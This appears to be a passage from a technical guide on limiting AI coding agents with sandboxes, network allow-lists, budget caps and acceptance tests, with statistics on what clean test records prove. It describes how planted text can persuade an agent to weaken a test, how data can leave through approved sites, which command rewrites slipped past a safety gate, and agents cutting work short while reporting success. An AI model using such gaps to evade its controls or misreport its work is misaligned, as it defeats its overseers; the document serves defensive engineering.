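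| Planted text persuades the agent to weaken a test | Nothing, because the agent may edit `tests` | The reviewer |

A sandbox can limit files, addresses and processor time because the operating system can measure them. The operating system cannot measure the price of a request or the purpose of an edit, so a sandbox cannot limit either.

If the agent's loop ran inside the sandbox, as it does in Anthropic's standard set-up for its Agent SDK, the operator would have to allow the model provider's address. That rule wouldn't limit the number of calls the agent could make. At $0.15 each, 10,000 calls would cost $1,500. The processor cap wouldn't prevent this, because an agent uses almost no processor time while it waits for a model's reply.

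A network rule that allows a payment service likewise treats a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment alike.

The two failures left to the reviewer can look like ordinary work. An upgrade may well require changes to a test, so the host can't refuse every test edit. A rule could forbid edits to particular tests, but someone would have to know in advance which ones the new library affects.

### Network allow-lists

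Many jobs need some network access. With an allow-list, the sandbox can contact only the listed sites. The operator can apply the list at several points, and different checks are possible at each.

A filter on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates site names into numerical addresses, can refuse to look up unlisted names. AWS's *Network architecture* describes one with two modes. Enforcement mode blocks unlisted names. Observation mode only records them, which helps show which sites a job needs but doesn't limit the agent. Even in enforcement mode, the filter acts only on lookups, so the network also needs a rule that restricts connections.

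A proxy can provide that rule if the sandbox has no other route out. Sandbox Runtime's proxy compares the requested name with the list. By default it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it relies on the name the sandboxed program supplies. Anthropic warns that code may therefore be able to reach unlisted sites. Operators who need a stronger guarantee can use a proxy that decrypts each request and checks its actual destination.

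The proxy should also check the IP address that a domain name resolves to. Otherwise, an approved name could point to a private service on the same machine or to the cloud address that provides credentials. Claude Code's proxy has refused such local addresses by default since version 2.1.284. It skips this check when it forwards traffic through a company's own proxy, so the company's proxy has to do the check instead.

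Entries should be equally precise about ports, the numbers that identify different services on a machine. In Claude Code, an entry without a port permits every port at that site. If a job only needs the web, its entry should name the web port so that it doesn't also allow access to a database on the same server.

When Claude Code runs in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, shell commands can reach any site the operator hasn't expressly denied, even if it isn't on the list of allowed sites. Turning on `strictAllowlist` makes the list binding in every mode. In ordinary use, a person can approve a new site for all future sessions, so the list can grow without anyone reviewing it as a whole. An unattended job should start with a fixed list and fail when it needs a site that isn't on it.

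Even a perfectly enforced list of approved addresses controls only where data can go, and many useful sites accept uploads. In the Cowork leak, a user's files left through an approved address, and Anthropic concluded that the sandbox had worked perfectly.

 

For each site on the list, the operator should therefore ask:

- Does it accept uploads, and can they go to an account that somebody else controls?
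- Can a request make the site contact a third address on the agent's behalf?
- Which credentials will the agent have there, and what else do they permit?

If a site accepts uploads that the job doesn't need, the operator can block them with a decrypting proxy or offer a host tool instead. Either is better than allowing all of `github.com`, which Anthropic cites as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out.

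Often a job needs only a few files from a site. In the upgrade job, the operator avoids the problem by downloading both versions of `datelib` in advance. If the operator can't tell beforehand which packages a job will need, they can run a mirror, a local copy of the package site that serves approved packages and accepts no uploads. The mirror needs no outside connection while the job runs, so even a request containing stolen data stays on the operator's server.

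## Testing the limits and setting them without stopping good work

A limit can fail to hold, or it can be so tight that legitimate jobs don't finish. An operator can test whether a limit holds before running any real jobs, but needs data from successful jobs to avoid setting it too tight.

### Acceptance tests with a scripted model

A real model is poorly suited to testing a limit because it may never attempt the forbidden action, and the test then passes without exercising the limit. A scripted stand-in avoids this problem. The host calls this small program in place of the model, and it returns prepared replies with fixed token counts and delays. It can be written to request a forbidden tool on the first turn of every test.

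The tests also need stand-ins for the model provider and the outside services. Each keeps its own record of the requests it receives, so the tester doesn't have to rely on the host's log.

The tests below use the upgrade job's limits of $2.00, 40 model calls and 30 minutes. Unless the table gives another price, each call reserves $0.28 and settles at $0.15. The parent test uses a version of the job that allows sub-agents.

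| Test | What the script does | Expected result | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap below the first call's cost | Starts a job with $0.10, when the input alone costs $0.12 | The host refuses the call, and the provider's record is empty | A "sent" entry in the ledger |
| Many calls at once | Requests 20 calls at the same moment | At most seven run at once, 12 run in total and spending ends at $1.80 | Spent plus reserved exceeds $2.00 at any point |
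| Restart in mid-job | Settles five calls and sends a sixth, and then the tester kills the host | The ledger shows $0.75 spent and $0.28 charged for the unknown call, and the deadline is unchanged | Spending back at $0.00, a later deadline, or the sixth call twice in the provider's record |
| Repeated failures | Requests the same failing test forever, at $0.02 a call | The host refuses the 41st model call, with $0.80 spent | A call counter that drops, or a second budget for the same job |
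| Parent ended first | Lends $0.50 to each of two children, and then the host ends the parent while both have calls open | Both children stop, their calls settle and only then do the loans close | A child's call dated after the parent's end, or a loan returned while a reservation is open |
| Deadline | Starts a background program during a test run and ignores every warning | The gateway refuses its requests from minute 30, and the program is gone seconds later | A request accepted after the deadline |
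| Protected items | Tries to write to each item in the inventory, with `edit_file` and from code in a test | Every item has the same hash as before | A changed hash, even if the log records a refusal |
| Unlisted tool | Calls `delete_branch`, which the host has installed but the grant omits | The log shows a refusal, and the tool's own record is empty | A tool result in the agent's record |
| Expired memory | Saves an invented fact, summarises it and searches for it after the expiry date | The fact is absent from the next model request | The fact, or the summary of it, in the text sent to the model |

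The test with 20 calls works because together they would cost $3.00, which is more than the budget. Khan's race between three sub-agents showed that a missing lock causes no visible overspending if the budget covers every call.

The write test should try both the `edit_file` tool and code in the sandbox, because the host may check `edit_file` correctly while sandbox code writes to the same file directly. The script should also try to read anything the agent must not read, such as credentials.

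### Tests that can fail

A host that refuses every call because its connection to the provider is broken still passes most of the tests in the table. Each test therefore needs a matching one that should succeed, such as a test that uses a listed tool or a memory that hasn't expired.

Khan ran into this problem when he compared his library with Agent Contracts. With a cap of about half a cent, both refused the first call in all 30 runs. This was correct, but it didn't test whether either would keep count correctly once calls were going through. So he had to raise the cap to two cents, and each system then allowed one call and refused the second.

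Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, show how a real model can make such a test uninformative. They gave an agent instructions for installing published skills and recorded how often it tried an action that their gate forbids. In an early version, it did so for four of 54 skills. In a later version, in which permitted commands really ran, it did so for 23 of 53, and the gate stopped all 23 attempts. They think the early figure was lower mainly because the agent spent its turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation step, though they also changed other things between versions. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which sells the gate, but they published the earlier figure along with the correction.

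The tester should also switch off each check and confirm that a test then fails. Zhang did this with Agent libOS. Removing the separation between agents' memory areas allowed two unauthorised effects, and removing the rule that narrows a child's permissions allowed one. But when he removed the approval check at the point where an operation touches a resource, all 33 tasks still passed their safety tests, and the only clue would have been that one task failed to complete. An operator whose safety tests still pass with a check removed needs another test for that check.

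A test that crashes or times out hasn't passed. Taneja and Weber found that their measuring scripts silently dropped cases where the classifier failed, so nobody could tell how many there were. Zhang's suite instead treats a result as invalid if the record of an effect is missing.

These tests take minutes and cost almost nothing, so the operator can run them after every change to the runtime, the sandbox or their settings. They can't show whether a real provider bills the way the stand-in does. To find out, the operator needs to make a few real calls and compare the ledger with the bill.

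### What zero failures can show

Agent libOS has one of the fuller published evaluations of this kind of runtime. In the scripted tests, all 33 tasks succeeded and passed their safety checks. None of the 119 effects was unauthorised, and the runtime blocked nothing it should have allowed.

Zhang also ran 12 workflows with a real model, three in each of four families: maintaining a code repository, handling a case in a customer portal, reconciling research sources and analysing data. In the portal job, the agent had to ignore a planted instruction, take account of a new request after a restart and issue exactly one partial refund. All 12 runs were safe and met the criteria for useful work.

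A clean record doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is *(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record can't rule out at 95% confidence:

*p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>*.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small drug studies in which no patient has the side effect being studied. For 119 trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit of about 2.5% on the failure rate. A system that fails in one of every 40 trials on average would still pass 119 in a row about one time in 20. For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

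| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 119 | 2.5% |
| 240 | 1.2% |

Some authors use a slightly different interval. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions for agents that manage computer networks, reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios with a policy gate. It gives an upper bound of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions, which it describes as an estimate for the sample tested. When a fixed list of allowed actions replaced the gate, 5% of the scenarios still ended in an unsafe action.

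For Agent libOS, even a bound of 2.5% is too low, because the 119 effects are not independent trials. They belong to 33 tasks, and effects in the same task share a script and a starting state, so one fault could affect several of them. Counting only the tasks as independent raises the bound to 8.7%.

Zhang's count of 119 includes only effects that took place, all of them permitted, so it leaves out the forbidden attempts that the runtime blocked. The plain wrapper let through 20 unauthorised effects on the same scripts, so the number of forbidden attempts may be closer to 20. Blocking all 20 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 13.9%.

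### Why hand-chosen tests support less

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations that will arise in use. Developers choose their tests by hand and tend to think of attacks they have already designed against, while attackers look for the ones they missed. A confidence interval does not account for this difference between the tests and real attacks.

The mix of tests can also change the result. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways that left their effect unchanged and checked whether their gate still recognised them. It recognised all 20 commands placed inside another command, but none of the three that downloaded a script in one step and ran it in the next, so an attacker would use the second technique. The gate's success rate was 75% averaged over all 59 rewritten commands, but 52% averaged over the eight techniques, because the techniques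 that were easy to recognise had the most examples.

Whether a test finds no violations also depends on how well the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report with no adverse events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. For a runtime, the equivalent question is whether the test environment would have recorded a forbidden effect if one had occurred.

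A low failure rate per action can still lead to frequent failures. Taneja and Weber calculate that if 0.5% of actions fail, 1,000 unattended actions will include about five failures, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

Scripted suites are still worth running because they show that the listed checks work on the listed cases. Zhang claims no more than this, and says that the results don't estimate the risk in open use. Each case needs to run only once, since a fixed rule that refuses `delete_branch` will refuse the same call in the same state every time.

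### How much work narrow tools can do

The safest tool list is useless if the agent can't do its job with it. Amazon's evaluation of L3M is a rare attempt to measure how much such restrictions hinder an agent's work. Eisenach and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 4.0.0, in which an agent receives a container and an instruction, and automatic tests grade the result. They chose 37 tasks that worked in their test environment and that Claude Code had finished in a median time of an hour or less in a public run. This choice may favour Claude Code a little.

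Every set-up used Claude Opus 5 with the same reasoning effort and output limit, a 75-minute deadline and three attempts per task. Claude Code ran with all its permission checks off. In the reviewed set-ups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined each shell call. The calls, tokens and minutes below are averages for successful attempts.

| Set-up | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Model calls | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
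|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M with a shell and review, two versions | 40.5% and 43.2% | 100.9 and 107.3 | 12.10 and 12.81 | 30.4 and 28.1 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |

In the last two set-ups, the agent had only tools that need no review because the runtime can undo their effects or a token limits them in advance. L3M solved 27.0% of the tasks with these tools, about two thirds of the 41.7% it solved with a shell.

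The ratio is less encouraging by other measures. Across all attempts, the agent succeeded 18 times without a shell and 34 times with one, a ratio of 53%. L3M without a shell solved 45% as many tasks as Claude Code. The samples are also small. The 27.0% represents ten tasks, and the apparent benefit of agent-written programs is one task.

Eisenach and colleagues say L3M lagged behind Claude Code because they had not tuned its prompts, tool descriptions or context handling. It also used far more tokens than Claude Code for a similar number of calls. Their explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require testing a tuned version.

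Terminal-Bench is hard for an agent without a shell because its tasks are varied and take place in a terminal. The upgrade job is the same every time, so its operator can supply a tool for each step. An operator with a repetitive job like this should rerun a few dozen finished jobs with the narrow tool list and count how many still succeed.

Reviewing shell calls had no clear effect on success, but it added time and expense. Shell calls made up a quarter of all tool calls, and each review added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds. The reviewer rated about two thirds of the reviewed calls safe at first and about 90% safe in the end. The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the call in another 2%. In 2.4% of cases the two models still disagreed, so a person would have to decide. The benchmark measures finished work, so these numbers don't show how often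 review would stop an attack.

### Choosing a cap from past runs

To choose a budget, the operator first runs a supervised pilot with a generous cap. For each successful job, the operator records the smallest cap under which the job would have finished. This is the peak total of spending and open reservations, plus any money the host holds back for the last call. As with the step budgets in Bounded Autonomy, it is slightly higher than the final cost because the last call needs its full reservation.

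Suppose 100 upgrade jobs succeeded in the pilot, with these invented results:

| Smallest sufficient cap | Successful jobs |
|---|---|
| Up to $0.80 | 50 |
| $0.81–$1.20 | 30 |
| $1.21–$1.60 | 12 |
| $1.61–$2.00 | 4 |
| $2.01–$3.00 | 3 |
| $3.01–$4.00 | 1 |

Suppose also that for every 100 good jobs, five get stuck in a loop and spend whatever they are allowed. Two possible caps compare as follows:

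| | Cap of $2.00 | Cap of $4.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Good jobs stopped, out of 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Most that one job can lose | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Most that these 105 jobs can lose | $210 | $420 |
| Spent on the five stuck jobs | up to $10 | up to $20 |
| Spent on good jobs that the cap stopped | up to $8 | $0 |

The expected waste is nearly the same, at up to $18 and $20, so the choice depends on the maximum loss and on whether anyone is available to help the four stopped jobs. If the company can't accept a loss of $420, it has to reject the higher cap or run fewer jobs, no matter how many good jobs the lower cap stops.

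*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a budget as a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate or roll back. That suggests a sensible compromise for work done in office hours, which is to stop the agent at $2.00, save its work and let a person decide whether to add more. If the jobs run overnight and must be ready by morning, a $4.00 limit may be better.

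The pilot also has to be large enough. No successful job out of 100 needed more than $4.00, but by the formula above, up to 3% of future jobs might. With a pilot of only 20 jobs, that figure would be 14%. Both figures again assume that the pilot jobs resemble the later ones, which is doubtful if the team tested only its small repositories.

Once a cap is in force, the records of successful jobs become misleading because they omit jobs that would have succeeded above the cap. Suppose the operator keeps the $2.00 cap for a year and then resets it to the 95th percentile of successful jobs' costs. If the work hasn't changed, the records contain only 96 of every 100 jobs that could have succeeded, and 92 of those 96 cost $1.60 or less. The new cap would be at most $1.60, which would stop at least eight of every 100 jobs instead of four. Repeating the exercise would lower the cap again. To avoid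 this, the operator should include the stopped jobs in the records and run a small random sample of jobs under a higher cap with somebody watching.

The same method works for minutes, calls and bytes. Limits on irreversible actions should instead be based on how much harm the company can accept. For example, the fact that past jobs each deleted 50 files is not reason enough alone to allow 50 deletions.

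### When models or prices change

A dollar cap suits only the prices it was set for. If prices rise by 25%, every pilot job that needed more than $1.60 will exceed the $2.00 cap, which will then stop eight good jobs instead of four. If prices halve, $2.00 pays for 25 of the worked example's calls instead of 12. A looping agent then has about twice as many chances to do damage before it reaches the cap, unless a separate cap limits its calls.

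A new model may split the same text into more tokens or write longer answers, and the price list may not show this. Khan treats his estimates as valid only for a particular provider and its method of counting tokens, and advises operators to record the version they tested.

Caching can have a similar effect. Khan notes that Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual price for input it has stored from an earlier request. If a change to the runtime prevents this reuse, the input in the worked example costs $0.12 instead of $0.012.

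The runtime also affects how many tokens and model calls an attempt uses. With the same model, L3M with a shell used 74% more tokens per successful attempt than Claude Code. Adding review roughly doubled the number of model calls. If the reviewer's calls count toward the same limit, a limit of 80 calls would cover an average successful attempt without review but not one with it.

The operator should therefore store each cap with the model, prices and runtime version it was set for. Before a change to any of these takes effect, the operator can rerun a few dozen finished jobs on copies of their repositories to check that the cap still fits, so that a bad cap doesn't make live jobs fail.

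### Signs of a badly set limit

The pilot suggests that with a $2.00 cap, agents will request more money on about four in 100 good jobs. If they request it on 30 in 100, something has changed, and the operator should check whether the extended jobs succeed. If most do, the cap is probably too low. If most use up the extra money and still fail, the agents are stuck, and a higher cap would only increase the cost of their failures.

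Jobs that end just under the cap are easier to miss, because the ledger shows no overspending. In the pilot, only four of 100 successful jobs cost between $1.61 and $2.00. If 20 jobs a day now end in that range and report success, some agents may be cutting work short to fit the budget, especially if the host shows them how much remains. A reviewer can compare a few of these jobs with cheaper ones and look for skipped tests or a missing part of the upgrade, which would confirm the problem.

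Silent truncation is the most deceptive sign, because an incomplete result can look complete. The host may lower a reply's maximum length to fit the remaining money, or a byte limit may cut off a file halfway. An agent that receives the first half of a test report may conclude that all the tests passed. Each cut should therefore leave a mark in the result and an entry in the log. Agent libOS does this for Git output, reporting the number of bytes and whether anything is missing. Even careful testers can overlook truncation. Taneja and Weber cut off long blocks of code at 2,000 characters and only later began to count how often this happened. They counted 45 cases.

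People also raise limits out of habit. Taneja and Weber cite the published plans of OpenClaw, an agent product, according to which users switch to unattended mode once approval requests arrive faster than they can read them, and then read none. This habit can show up early in the host's log, typically as approvals within a second or two, the same increase for every job, and temporary increases that nobody has reversed.

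A run of good results is a weak reason to relax a limit. Ten clean approvals in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. Taneja and Weber calculate that ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 clean approvals in a row, and ruling out a rate above 2% takes 149. More are needed if the actions resemble one another. The agent also built this record under review, so if the reviewer was catching the bad requests, the record is little evidence of how the agent would behave without review.

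Some actions should stay limited however good the agent's record is. Taneja and Weber's gate always requires approval for deployments, access to credentials and destructive commands, because past success doesn't make a deleted database recoverable. An increase to an ordinary budget should expire when the job that needed it ends, and the standing cap should change only after someone has reviewed the costs again.
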